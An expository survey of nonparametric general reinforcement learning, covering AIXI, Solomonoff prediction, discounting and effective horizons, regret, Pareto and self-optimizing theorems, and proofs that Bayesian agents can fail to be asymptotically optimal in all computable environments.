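# Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning: What Can Be Guaranteed Across All Computable Environments

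## What general reinforcement learning asks of an agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward, a number it receives after every action. Most of the theory assumes that the environment has a limited number of states, that the agent can see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. General reinforcement learning makes none of these assumptions. The environment's response may depend on anything that has happened since the start, the agent may be unable to observe most of what matters, and some mistakes may be permanent.

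In nonparametric general reinforcement learning, the subject of Leike's 2016 doctoral thesis of the same name, an agent starts with an infinite list of possible environments, usually every environment that a computer program could simulate, and does not know which one is real. The theory goes back to AIXI, an agent Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 that plans for a weighted average of all those environments. The theory is about what is possible in principle, and its agents mostly have unlimited computing time. As Leike points out, unlimited computing makes chess trivial because a program can search the whole game tree, but an agent that doesn't know which environment it is in still has to find out.

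### The loop, and the value of a policy

At each time step $t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. The history is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. A policy maps each history to an action, or to probabilities over actions. An environment maps each history and action to probabilities over the next percept. In Leike's example, the agent is a robot. Its actions are motor commands and outgoing data packets, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from either a human supervisor or a module that checks whether a preset goal has been met.

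The policy needs a response to every possible history, and even with only two actions and two percepts there are 4^10 histories of ten steps, about a million. In general, a shorter summary of the history is not sufficient, because an environment could show a code at step 5 and require it at step 5,000.

The framework has two restrictions that are easy to miss. Percepts cannot depend on later actions, and the agent and environment are separate, interacting only through actions and percepts. *AIXIJS* (Aslanides, 2016) describes this picture as implicitly dualistic, since a real agent is part of the world it acts on. The theorems assume this separation, which is accurate for a program that plays chess or a video game but an idealization for a robot whose hardware can break or whose reward module somebody can tamper with.

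To compare policies one needs a single number for how well things will go from here. A discount function attaches a nonnegative weight $\gamma_k$ to each step $k$, with a finite total. Write $\Gamma_t$ for the weight that remains from step $t$ onwards, $\gamma_t + \gamma_{t+1} + \dots$, and $h$ for the history before step $t$. The value of policy $\pi$ in environment $\nu$ is then

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\, \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[\, \sum_{k=t}^{\infty} \gamma_k r_k \;\middle|\; h \right]$$

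The value of a policy after a given history is the expected weighted sum of the future rewards it earns in the environment, divided by the total remaining weight $\Gamma_t$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this division keeps the value between 0 and 1, and a steady reward of ½ has value ½ at every time step. Without it, every value would shrink to zero as the remaining weight ran out, and a bad agent would appear to catch up with a good one even if it never improved. The optimal value is the highest value that any policy attains from the same history, and a policy is optimal in an environment if it attains that value after every history.

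### Discounting and the effective horizon

Rewards are usually weighted because their plain sum may be infinite, but weights can also stop an agent from putting off a reward forever. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) describes an agent that can collect a reward only once. The reward is $(k-1)/k$ if the agent collects it at step $k$, and all other rewards are zero. An agent that lives forever and maximizes total reward always does better to wait one more step, so it never collects and gets zero. Looking a fixed two steps ahead does not help, because at every step the reward for collecting at the next step, $k/(k+1)$, is larger than the reward for collecting now. With weights of $0.99^k$, the agent collects at step 10 or step 11, which tie exactly, and receives about 0.9 before weighting.

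Each weight is attached to a numbered step and does not depend on the agent's current age. An agent that plans at step 1 to take some action at step 10 therefore still agrees with the plan when it reaches step 10. The two-step planner, however, keeps revising its plan because its window moves forward with it.

The effective horizon measures how far ahead a discounting agent looks. At step $t$, for a tolerance $\varepsilon$, it is the smallest number of steps $k$ for which $\Gamma_{t+k}/\Gamma_t \le \varepsilon$. Whatever happens after those $k$ steps can change the value by at most $\varepsilon$, so an agent that plans only up to the horizon loses very little.

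Geometric discounting is the standard choice. With a factor of 0.99, the remaining weight shrinks by 1% with each step, so the ratio is $0.99^k$. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the agent looks 459 steps ahead at every age, because the ratio first falls to 0.01 or below at $k = 459$, whatever the value of $t$. With the weights $\gamma_k = 1/(k(k+1))$, the horizon depends on age. Each weight equals $1/k - 1/(k+1)$, so the sum from $t$ onwards telescopes to $\Gamma_t = 1/t$, and the ratio is $t/(t+k)$. This reaches 0.01 when $t + k = 100t$, so the horizon is $99t$ steps, which is proportional to the agent's age.

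The last two columns of the table show how the difference affects a choice. They give the value, at step $t$, of an offer with no reward for 459 steps and a reward of 1 at every step after that.

| Step $t$ | Horizon, factor 0.99 | Horizon, weights 1/(k(k+1)) | Offer, factor 0.99 | Offer, weights 1/(k(k+1)) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 459 | 99 | 0.01 | 0.002 |
| 10 | 459 | 990 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
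| 1,000 | 459 | 99,000 | 0.01 | 0.69 |

Hutter argues against a constant horizon because for every horizon some task needs a longer one. Five moves are plenty for tic-tac-toe but far too few for chess. He also finds a growing horizon rather human, since people of age $k$ years seldom plan for more than about the next $k$ years. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes an extreme version, in which the weight of a step depends on the length of the shortest program that outputs its number, and the horizon grows faster than any computable function. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) found that the existence of agents with certain long-run guarantees depends on how fast the horizon grows, so theorems about such guarantees should include the discount function among their assumptions.

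### What the general setting gives up and what it keeps

Reinforcement learning theory usually studies finite Markov decision processes. In such a process, the current observation is the state, there are finitely many states, and the next percept depends only on the current state and the action. Theorems about these processes commonly also require that the agent can always get from any state to any other.

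The general setting first drops the assumption that the agent can observe the full state of its environment. Leike's example is a trip to the supermarket, where you have to remember what is missing at home because you cannot see it from the shop. An agent in this position needs memory to act well, even after it has learned everything about shops.

General reinforcement learning also drops the assumption that the environment has finitely many states. Formally, any environment can still be described by states if the entire history is taken as the state, but histories only get longer, so no state occurs twice. This rules out methods that learn by visiting each state many times.

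The third loss is recovery from mistakes, and it is the most damaging. An Atari game restarts after the player loses, so an agent can learn which actions are fatal by trying them. A robot that drives off a cliff can't use what it learns. The missing assumption is ergodicity, which says that the agent reaches every state from every other in finite expected time, whatever it does. A weaker version requires only that some policy gets it there. A trap is a situation of permanently low reward that no later action can leave, and it violates both versions if there is anything better outside it.

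The framework still assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the sets of actions and percepts are finite. The first assumption loses little generality if rewards are bounded, because shifting and rescaling them doesn't change which policies are optimal. The second means that only finitely many deterministic policies differ within the first $t$ steps. Together with the finite total weight, this guarantees that every environment has an optimal policy. Without this guarantee, there might be no optimal policy to compare an agent with, as in the case of the agent that could always gain by waiting.

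The other two assumptions concern what the agent knows at the start. The first is that the set of environments the agent considers possible, called the environment class, is countable, meaning its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The second is that the true environment is in this class, which the literature calls the realizable case.

### What "nonparametric" means

A parametric learner is given the form of its environment and learns by estimating a fixed set of unknown numbers. For a slot machine with two arms that pay 0 or 1, these are the two payout probabilities. For a Markov decision process with 10 states and 4 actions, they are 360 transition probabilities (9 free numbers for each of the 40 state-action pairs) and, if rewards depend only on the pair, 40 rewards. If the estimates are nearly right, the estimated environment behaves much like the true one, at least for a while.

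In the nonparametric case there is still a class of candidate environments, but they can't all be described by filling in the same fixed, finite list of numbers. The class of all computable environments contains two-armed slot machines, processes with a billion states, a chess opponent, and an environment that behaves like a slot machine until step one million and then like the chess opponent. Because the class is countable, each environment can be assigned a number, but that number is not a useful parameter. Environments 17 and 18 may have nothing in common, so an agent gains nothing from knowing the number approximately, and the numbers needed to cover the whole class have no maximum length.

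An agent learns in such a class by shifting belief among hypotheses, each a complete description of an environment. A percept that contradicts a deterministic candidate eliminates it, while a percept that is unlikely under a stochastic candidate only makes that candidate less credible. The agent may never identify the true environment, because infinitely many candidates can agree with everything it has seen and differ on what would follow actions it has not tried.

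### Why computable environments

Hutter (2002), in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, states that considering every environment, computable or not, gives negative results at best. For any history and any expectation about the next percept, some environment in this class fits the history but violates the expectation. An agent that spreads belief over the class also cannot give every environment positive weight, because there are uncountably many environments and the weights could not add up to one.

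So the class of environments needs some restriction, and computability is about the mildest anyone has proposed. An environment is computable if a program can calculate its percept probabilities to any desired accuracy. Since programs are finite texts, one can list them, so the class of computable environments is countable.

The argument that computability is a weak assumption draws on both the theory of computation and physics. Lattimore and Hutter start from the Church-Turing thesis, the hypothesis that a Turing machine can compute anything that is intuitively computable. Applied to physics, it becomes the stronger claim that the universe is computable, perhaps with the help of random noise. They acknowledge that the thesis is unprovable. Leike adds that quantum mechanics and general relativity are computable theories in their current form, and that no evidence points to an incomputable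 universe. He also notes that a system of finite volume and finite energy can hold only a finite amount of information and can change state only finitely often per unit of time. Most problems in artificial intelligence also fall in the class of computable environments, including partly observable processes with finitely many states, provided their probabilities are computable numbers.

This argument seems persuasive for the laws of nature. It is less persuasive for the agent's surroundings, because the strongest agents in the theory are incomputable, so an environment that contains a second such agent falls outside the class. Research since 2020 has also asked which guarantees remain when the true environment is missing from the agent's list. Even if the true environment is on the list and the agent has unlimited computing time, the agent can still fail badly, and the smallest example needs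 a list of only two environments.

### Two doors

Behind one door is reward 1 at every step forever. Behind the other is reward 0 forever. The agent's first action, $\alpha$ or $\beta$, opens one of the doors, the first reward arrives at once, and no later action makes any difference. In environment $\mu_1$ action $\alpha$ leads to reward 0 and action $\beta$ to reward 1. In environment $\mu_2$ the doors have changed places. The agent knows all this except which of the two environments it is in. (Leike takes the example from Hutter's 2005 book on universal artificial intelligence, where the doors are heaven and hell.)

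An optimal policy for $\mu_1$ must open $\beta$ with certainty, and an optimal policy for $\mu_2$ must open $\alpha$ with certainty. No policy can do both, so none is optimal in both environments.

Regret measures the size of this failure. A policy's regret over $m$ steps is the expected total reward of the best policy for the true environment, run from the start, minus the policy's own expected total reward. Suppose the agent picks $\alpha$ with probability $p$. In $\mu_1$ the best policy collects $m$ and the agent expects $(1-p)m$, so its regret is $pm$. In $\mu_2$ its regret is $(1-p)m$. The two add up to $m$ whatever $p$ is, so at least one of them is $m/2$ or more. Tossing a fair coin gives exactly $m/2$ in each. When regret grows in proportion to time, the average loss per step does not shrink to zero. Leike counts a class of problems as learnable only if some algorithm guarantees slower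 growth than that, so by this standard the general problem is not learnable.

This happens because the agent cannot undo its first choice. The class has only two environments, both deterministic and trivially computable, and a single percept identifies the true one, but that percept arrives after the agent has chosen. If the agent could choose a door again at every step, it could try $\alpha$ once and switch if the reward was 0, so its regret would never exceed 1.

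An agent can achieve sublinear regret in a finite Markov decision process with a way back from every state. For a process with $S$ states and $A$ actions, Leike quotes a bound on regret over $m$ steps of order $dS\sqrt{Am}$, up to logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the diameter, roughly how many steps it takes to get from one state to another. Because $\sqrt{m}$ grows more slowly than $m$, the average regret per step tends to zero. In the two-door environments, no path leads from one side to the other, so the diameter is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee.

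Regret also differs from value because it ignores the discount. An agent with discount factor 0.99 might face a permanent choice between reward 1 for the first 69 steps followed by nothing, and nothing for 69 steps followed by reward 1 forever. The first option has value 0.5002 and the second 0.4998, so the optimal discounted policy takes the first. Its regret after $m$ steps (for $m$ above 138) is $m - 138$. Although the agent knows its environment completely and maximizes discounted value, its regret grows linearly because it is short-sighted and cannot reverse its choice.

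An agent therefore can't be expected to do as well in every environment as a policy built for that environment, so "performing well in every environment" needs a weaker definition. One option is to average over the environments with weights, as AIXI does, but with two doors the agent's choice then depends only on the weights. Another is to require that no other policy do at least as well everywhere and better somewhere, but every policy meets that requirement here, including the coin toss. A third, the idea behind asymptotic optimality, is to compare the agent only with what is still attainable from its own history. Once the agent has opened a door, it meets this standard even if it chose the wrong one, because no policy could do better from there. Lattimore and Hutter noticed this about their own definitions and thought it unavoidable when learning in environments where mistakes can't be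 undone.

The remaining option is to exclude environments in which a single action can permanently limit the agent's future reward. *On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) does this with a stability condition, under which a single policy can approach the best average reward in every member of a countable class of environments. However, the agent has no safe way to check whether its own environment meets the condition. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) lists the optimality criteria proposed up to then, gives an objection to each, and leaves open what a good criterion for a generally intelligent agent would be.

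## 2000–2007: AIXI and the first guarantees

Hutter built AIXI by adding actions to an older theory of prediction. In prediction, a forecast has no effect on what happens next, so there are no traps, and a single predictor can do well on every computable source of data. Ray Solomonoff found such a predictor in the 1960s. Much of the early work on AIXI was about which of the predictor's guarantees still hold when the agent's choices influence the data.

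### Predicting with every program at once

A predictor has to favour some continuations over others before it sees any data. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) illustrate this in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* with an unknown function that maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a number in the same range. It sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict where it sends 0. Of the 19^16 functions that fit the data, exactly one in nineteen sends 0 to any given number in the range. A predictor that starts by treating all functions as equally likely therefore learns nothing about where 0 goes from the other inputs.

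Solomonoff favoured short programs. Take a universal Turing machine $U$, which is a machine that can run any program, and feed it the results of fair coin flips as its program. Let $\xi(x)$ be the probability that the output starts with the string $x$. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so

$$\xi(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

where the sum runs over the programs whose output starts with $x$. (A program here means the bits that the machine has read by the time it has printed $x$.) The forecast that the next bit is 1 is $\xi(x1)/\xi(x)$. A program that prints a wrong bit drops out of the sum, and the surviving programs make the next forecast.

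One can also write $\xi$ as a Bayesian mixture $\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\nu(x)$ over a countable class that includes every computable probability distribution. The weight $w_\nu$ is $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A sum of nonnegative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so if $\mu$ is the true distribution, $\xi(x) \ge w_\mu\,\mu(x)$ for every string $x$. The proofs below rely mainly on this property, which is called dominance.

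Suppose a 20-bit program prints the true sequence. Then $\xi$ never falls below $2^{-20}$ on any initial piece of it. Each time the predictor gives the correct next bit a probability of ½ or less, $\xi$ of the observed string falls by at least half, so this can happen at most 20 times in the whole infinite sequence. A forecast below 0.9 for the correct bit costs more than 0.152 halvings, so at most 131 forecasts can be that poor. The general bound for a deterministic sequence is

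$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\bigl(1-\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t})\bigr)^2 \;\le\; \tfrac12 \ln 2\cdot K(x_{1:\infty})$$

which is 6.9 in this case. Since the infinite sum is finite, the probability of the correct bit must tend to 1.

Solomonoff proved a similar bound for random sequences in 1978. The expected sum of squared differences between the forecast and the true probability of the next bit is at most $\frac12 \ln 2 \cdot K(\mu)$, up to a constant. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also bounds losses. If a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes $L$ errors in expectation, the universal predictor makes at most $2\ln 2\cdot K(\mu) + 2\sqrt{L \ln 2\cdot K(\mu)}$ more. With 20 bits of complexity and 1,000 unavoidable errors in 10,000 forecasts, that is at most about 263 extra errors, or 2.6% of forecasts. With 100,000 unavoidable errors in a million forecasts, it is at most about 2,380, or 0.24%.

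These bounds limit the total error but not when it occurs. Hutter (2009) points out in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* that the forecasts stay comparatively poor at steps whose number has a short description, such as one million. This happens because "continue as before until step one million, then change" is also a short program.

The constant $K$ also depends on the choice of universal machine. Switching machines changes $K$ by a bounded amount, but that amount need not be small compared with 20 bits. Ebtekar and colleagues accept that any prior expresses a preference for simplicity in some description language. They propose measuring program length relative to the information a predictor already has. A rival predictor can then do better only to the extent that its code contains further information about the data. This makes the preference easier to defend, but the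 predictor still has a starting point that data cannot justify.

### From forecasts to actions

AIXI uses programs that read the agent's actions and print percepts. At step $k$ of a life that ends at step $m$, it takes the action

$$\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Bigl(\sum_{i=k}^{m} r_i\Bigr)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})\,=\,e_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a_{1:m}$ and $e_{1:m}$ stand for all the actions and percepts from step 1 to step $m$. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum is the total weight of the programs $q$ that reproduce every past observation and reward and would produce one particular future if the agent took the actions $a_k$ to $a_m$. The bracket before it is the reward the agent would collect in that future. The alternating sums and maxima work backwards from step $m$, averaging over what the environment might return and choosing the best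 action at each step. The agent takes the first action of the resulting plan, receives a percept and calculates again. It needs no separate learning rule, because programs that contradict the history drop out of the last sum. Noisy environments need no special treatment, since they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

A small example shows how this produces exploration. Suppose an agent has two levers. The left one always gives a reward of ½, and the right one always gives 0 in environment A and 1 in environment B. These are the only two candidate environments, and the program for B is four bits longer, so the weights are 16/17 for A and 1/17 for B. Pulling the left lever for all $m$ steps gives a total reward of $m/2$. Pulling the right lever once reveals the environment, and using the better lever from then on gives an expected total of $m/17 + (16/17)(m-1)/2$. The two plans tie at $m =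 16$. At $m = 17$, exploring gives 8.53 and staying with the left lever gives 8.50, so the agent tries the right lever first, despite the 16/17 probability that it always gives 0.

The designer has to choose the agent's lifetime $m$, and letting $m$ go to infinity can make the agent put off its reward forever, as in the earlier example of a reward that grows with waiting. Discounting future rewards avoids this. In the discounted version, AIXI is the policy with the highest value in the mixture $\xi$. Both versions are incomputable because no program can determine the weights exactly.

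### What the agent learns about its own policy

Dominance carries over to agents if one holds the policy fixed. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\nu$ together give every history a probability, $\nu^\pi(h)$, and the mixture satisfies $\xi^\pi(h) \ge w_\mu\,\mu^\pi(h)$ just as it does for passive data. It follows that the agent learns the value of the policy it follows:

$$V^\pi_\xi(h) - V^\pi_\mu(h) \to 0$$

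with probability one, along the histories that $\pi$ produces in the true environment $\mu$. This result is known as on-policy value convergence.

The proof uses the ratio $\xi^\pi(h)/\mu^\pi(h)$, which never falls below $w_\mu$ as the history grows. Its expected next value, calculated with the true probabilities, is never higher than its current value. A nonnegative quantity of this kind (a supermartingale) converges to a finite limit with probability one. If the mixture and the true environment kept making different forecasts, new percepts would keep moving the ratio, so their forecasts must converge. The full theorem extends this agreement from the next percept to the whole infinite future, so the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to any event tends to zero. Since a value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, two values cannot differ by more than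 this largest difference.

The theorem does not require a particular discount function or an environment where the agent can recover from mistakes. Leike credits Hutter's 2005 book with a weaker version, in which the gap between estimated and true value vanishes in expectation. However, an agent can correctly estimate the value of its own policy and still not know how to choose a good one.

The lever example shows that an agent can predict its own rewards correctly and still never learn that another action is better. Suppose the true environment is B, where the right lever pays 1, and the agent's discount factor is 0.9. Under the mixture, pulling the left lever forever has value ½, while trying the right lever once and then using the better one has value 1/17 + (16/17) × 0.45, or about 0.48. The agent therefore pulls the left lever. The reward of ½ is equally likely in A and B, so the weights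 stay at 16/17 and 1/17, and the agent makes the same choice at every later step. Its estimate of its own value is exactly right from the start, but its estimate of the right lever's payout stays at 1/17 forever, although the true payout is 1.

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* already identifies this obstacle. It defines a "uniform" environment as one where the forecast error for untried actions is at most a constant multiple of the error for the actions taken. In such environments, an agent with a bounded horizon eventually chooses well. In the lever example, the error is 0 for the left lever and 16/17 for the right, so no constant satisfies the definition. Hutter concedes that uniformity also fails in important environments.

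### Pareto optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy has at least the same value in every environment of the class and a higher value in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that the Bayesian policy, which maximizes value in the mixture, has this property for every countable class and every choice of positive weights.

The proof uses the fact that a policy's value in the mixture is the weighted average of its values in the individual environments. A policy that did at least as well as the Bayesian policy in every environment and better in at least one would have a higher weighted average, which is impossible because the Bayesian policy already has the highest average.

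Hutter regarded this as a necessary condition for optimality, and he was right not to claim more, since Leike later reported that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. Hutter also wanted to exclude policies that accept a tiny loss in a few environments for a large gain in many others. His stronger property, balanced Pareto optimality, compares the Bayesian policy with any other policy $\pi$:

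$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\bigl(V^{\text{Bayes}}_\nu - V^\pi_\nu\bigr) \ge 0$$

In the lever example with discount factor 0.9, the Bayesian policy has value 0.5 in both environments. A policy that tries the right lever once has value 0.45 in A and 1 in B, so it loses 0.05 in A and gains 0.5 in B. After weighting, the loss is 0.047 and the gain is 0.029, so the inequality holds. If A and B had equal weights, the gain would exceed the loss and the Bayesian policy would try the right lever. The property depends on the weights, so it is only as convincing as the reasons for choosing them.

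*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also considers simply calling AIXI optimal by construction. Statisticians commonly call the Bayesian solution to a bandit problem (a choice among slot machines with unknown payouts) optimal in this sense, because it maximizes expected reward under the chosen prior. Theorems comparing AIXI with an agent that knows the environment would then measure how much harder the problem is when the environment is unknown. This settles how the word "optimal" is used, but an agent stuck on the wrong lever still loses half its attainable reward.

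### The self-optimizing theorem

Hutter's other result from 2002 concerns the true environment. A sequence of policies, one for each lifetime $m$, is self-optimizing in a class if, in every environment in the class, its average reward per step approaches the best possible average as $m$ grows. Hutter proved that if any such sequence exists for a class, the Bayesian policies are self-optimizing too, even though the agent isn't told which policies succeed.

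Let $\Delta_\nu(\pi)$ be the amount by which the average reward of $\pi$ in $\nu$ falls short of the best possible, and let $\tilde\pi$ be a self-optimizing policy. Then

$$w_\mu\,\Delta_\mu(\text{Bayes}) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\Delta_\nu(\text{Bayes}) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu\,\Delta_\nu(\tilde\pi) \;\to\; 0$$

The first inequality holds because no shortfall is negative. The second holds because the Bayesian policy maximizes the weighted average reward, so it also minimizes the weighted average shortfall. The last sum tends to zero even if the class is infinite and $\tilde\pi$ learns at a different speed in each environment. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, we can choose finitely many environments so that the rest have a total weight below $\varepsilon$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the rest contribute at most $\varepsilon$ to the sum. The shortfalls in the chosen environments all tend to zero.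 Dividing by $w_\mu$ gives the theorem.

This version compares different agents, each planning for its own fixed lifetime, rather than following one agent over time. Hutter therefore proved a discounted version in which a single agent's value from its current history onwards approaches the optimal value. The proof must use posterior weights, which change with the data, and it would fail if the weight of the true environment went to zero. The supermartingale argument from on-policy convergence rules this out with probability one. The discounted version also requires a stronger premise, that good policies exist from whatever action history the Bayesian agent has produced.

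The main example is the class of ergodic finite Markov decision processes, where Hutter assumes only that some policy keeps visiting every state. A self-optimizing policy can act at random for the first $m^{2/3}$ steps, estimate the transition probabilities, and then follow the best policy for the estimated process. In a lifetime of a million steps, it explores for 10,000, or 1% of the total. This leaves an estimation error of about 1%, since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of observations. The losses from exploration and estimation error both shrink in proportion to $m^{-1/3}$. For a finite class, the Bayesian agent inherits this rate.

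There are uncountably many such processes, so the theorem applies to a countable subset, such as those with rational transition probabilities. Bandits and classification tasks are special cases. Hutter also lists repeated games, prediction problems and some partly observable processes, but does not include the proofs.

In the discounted version, the effective horizon has to grow without limit, as the lever example shows. With discount factor 0.9, the next step always carries 10% of the remaining weight, so the relative loss from trying the right lever never shrinks. With the weights $1/(k(k+1))$, the next step at time $t$ carries a fraction $1/(t+1)$ of the remaining weight. Under these weights, the same Bayesian agent, still assigning probability 1/17 to B, pulls the left lever until about step 30, then tries the right one. If the environment is B, it keeps pulling the right lever.

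The guarantee can be slow to take hold because the proof divides by the weight of the true environment. If that weight is $2^{-20}$, and the self-optimizing policy's shortfall is exactly $m^{-1/3}$ in every environment, the bound on the Bayesian shortfall drops to 0.01 only after about $10^{24}$ steps. In prediction, the same weight allowed at most 20 badly wrong forecasts.

Part of this difference is unavoidable. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes environments in which one of $N$ actions gives a reward of 1 and the rest give 0. Whatever order an agent tries the actions in, it fails $N-1$ times in the environment where the rewarded action comes last. With about a million actions, specifying the right one takes about 20 bits, so no general error bound that depends only on the environment's complexity can be much lower than $2^{20}$. A predictor sees the correct answer after every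 mistake, but an agent in these environments learns only that its last guess was wrong.

The average-reward theorem guarantees nothing for the class of all computable environments, because its premise is false for that class. The class contains both versions of the two doors, and no policy does well in both. Hutter remarks that an agent cannot be blamed for failing at tasks that no policy can solve.

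### The conjecture and the 2009 list

*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also proposes a weaker criterion, which compares each of AIXI's actions with the one an agent that knew the environment would take after the same history. AIXI counts as asymptotically optimal if the expected fraction of differing actions in the first $n$ steps tends to zero as $n$ grows. Under this criterion, opening the wrong door counts as a single mistake, which Hutter considers fairer to an agent that had no information to guide its choice. He suggests giving little weight to differences between actions of nearly equal value.

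Hutter claimed that AIXI, with a horizon that grows without limit, meets this standard in every environment "of relevance". He added the qualification because he wasn't sure whether some strange environments might be exceptions. He gave no proof, though he thought one might be feasible. The lever example doesn't contradict his claim, because the agent gets stuck there only when its horizon stays short. Proofs published in 2010 and 2011 refuted the conjecture for the computable class.

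When Hutter took stock in 2009, he counted the Pareto and self-optimizing results as support for AIXI but did not think them strong enough to remove all doubt. Even prediction had gaps. Imagine a sequence in which every even-numbered bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. A child would soon predict the even bits, but nobody knew whether Solomonoff's predictor would. Leike reports the answer, found in 2011. The predictor succeeds if one rescales its probabilities to add up to one, and can fail otherwise. (They may add up to less, because some programs stop printing.)

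It was also not known whether AIXI predicts as well as the predictor inside it. For deterministic sequences, Hutter's error bound for a version that looks one step ahead was on the order of $2^K$, compared with roughly $K$ for Solomonoff's method. He also asked how fast the mixture's forecasts converge as the horizon grows.

He ranked the grain of truth problem as the most important on the list and thought a solution should earn a Nobel Prize or a Turing Award. The problem arises when two AIXI agents meet, since each faces an environment outside its own class. The search for a "natural" universal Turing machine, which would fix the constants in the bounds, came second. The question of how much AIXI depends on its parameters, including the choice of machine, came last. He expected the answer to be "essentially not at all", but had no proof.

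Hutter thought the most important question about optimality for a single agent was in what sense an agent can be optimal when its environment could be any computable one. He also thought this question was the least defined. He saw the main difficulty as finding a definition of optimality strong enough to be meaningful but weak enough for some agent to satisfy.

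## 2010–2011: proofs that some guarantees cannot be had

The first answers to Hutter's question about optimality were mostly negative. In 2010 Laurent Orseau proved that AIXI does not meet the standard Hutter had conjectured for it. A year later Lattimore and Hutter made that standard precise so they could ask whether any other agent could meet it.

### Four kinds of asymptotic optimality

Let $\mu$ be the true environment and $h_{<t}$ the history that policy $\pi$ has produced in it before step $t$. The gap at step $t$ is

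$$g_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t})$$

which is the best value still attainable from that history, minus the value the agent will get by carrying on with its own policy. A policy is asymptotically optimal in a class if the gap tends to zero in every environment of the class. Since the gap can depend on chance, "tends to zero" has several meanings. Lattimore and Hutter defined the strong and weak versions, and Leike sets out all four.

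| Kind | Requirement as $t$ grows |
| --- | --- |
| Strong | $g_t \to 0$ with probability one |
| In mean | the expected value of $g_t$ tends to 0 |
| In probability | for every $\varepsilon > 0$, the probability that $g_t > \varepsilon$ tends to 0 |
| Weak | the average of $g_1, \dots, g_t$ tends to 0 with probability one |

Strong optimality implies the other three. Optimality in mean and in probability are equivalent because the gap always lies between 0 and 1. If the gap exceeds 0.01 with probability at most 0.01, its expected value is at most 0.02. Conversely, if its expected value is 0.0001, the probability that it exceeds 0.01 is at most 0.01.

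Neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other. Suppose one lever gives a reward of 1 and another gives ½, and the discount factor is 0.9. An agent that pulls the worse lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on does so ten times in the first 1,000 steps. The average gap between its value and the optimal value tends to zero, so the agent is weakly optimal here. But the gap is at least 0.05 at every step where it pulls the worse lever. Because those pulls are not random, the expected gap is also at least 0.05 at those steps and does not tend to zero, so the agent is not optimal in mean.

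For the reverse case, consider an agent whose life is split into blocks, each twice as long as the one before. At the start of block $n$, the agent chooses with probability $1/n$ to pull the worse lever for the whole block. The probability of a bad block tends to zero, so the expected gap does too. However, the sum $1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots$ is infinite, so with probability one infinitely many blocks are bad. By the time a bad block ends, it makes up about half of the agent's life so far, so the average gap keeps returning to about ¼ or more.

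All four definitions use the agent's own history, so, as with the two doors, an agent in a trap counts as optimal even if it entered the trap on purpose. Lattimore and Hutter point out that the same is true of a popular kind of guarantee for finite Markov decision processes, which limits, with high probability, the number of clearly suboptimal steps. The discounted self-optimizing property from 2002, as they formulate it, is more demanding in that the gap must close on every history, including those that other policies produced.

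### Why a Bayesian agent stops exploring

In the earlier lever example, a growing horizon got the Bayesian agent to try the better lever, because a trial took only one step. In Orseau's construction, exploration takes longer as the horizon grows, so a growing horizon no longer gets the agent to explore.

Lattimore and Hutter summarize the 2010 result as showing that no Bayesian agent with a static prior (weights fixed before the first step) is even weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Orseau returned to the problem in *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions* (2013). In Leike's proof of the theorem from that paper, the gap is exactly ½ at every step from some point on.

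The proof starts with an environment $\mu$ that has two actions, "stay" and "explore". Staying gives a reward of ½. Exploring at step $t$ gives no reward for a full effective horizon with tolerance $1/t$, after which the agent can choose again. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent goes 688 steps without reward if it explores at step 1,000, and 1,375 if it explores at step 1,000,000. The value of exploring at step $t$ is at most $1/t$, because at most $1/t$ of the discount weight from step $t$ onward falls after the unrewarded steps.

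Suppose the Bayesian agent explored infinitely often in $\mu$. Its true value at those times would tend to zero, and by on-policy value convergence, so would its estimate of that value. But since $\mu$ is deterministic, nothing the agent sees contradicts it, and the posterior weight of $\mu$ never drops below its prior weight $w_\mu$. Staying forever has value ½ in $\mu$, and so at least $w_\mu/2$ in the mixture. The Bayesian agent maximizes value in the mixture, so its estimate can't fall below the positive number $w_\mu/2$. The agent therefore stops exploring before some step $t_0$. The proof gives no upper bound on $t_0$, since on-policy convergence comes without a rate.

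Another environment, $\nu$, is identical to $\mu$ before $t_0$, but in $\nu$ exploring from $t_0$ onwards gives a reward of 1 immediately and forever. The agent's history is the same in both, so in $\nu$ it also keeps staying and receives ½ per step when it could receive 1. The agent gave $\nu$ positive weight from the start, because $\nu$ is computable, and has never seen evidence against it. It still doesn't explore because, by its own weights, the expected loss from exploring is greater than the expected gain.

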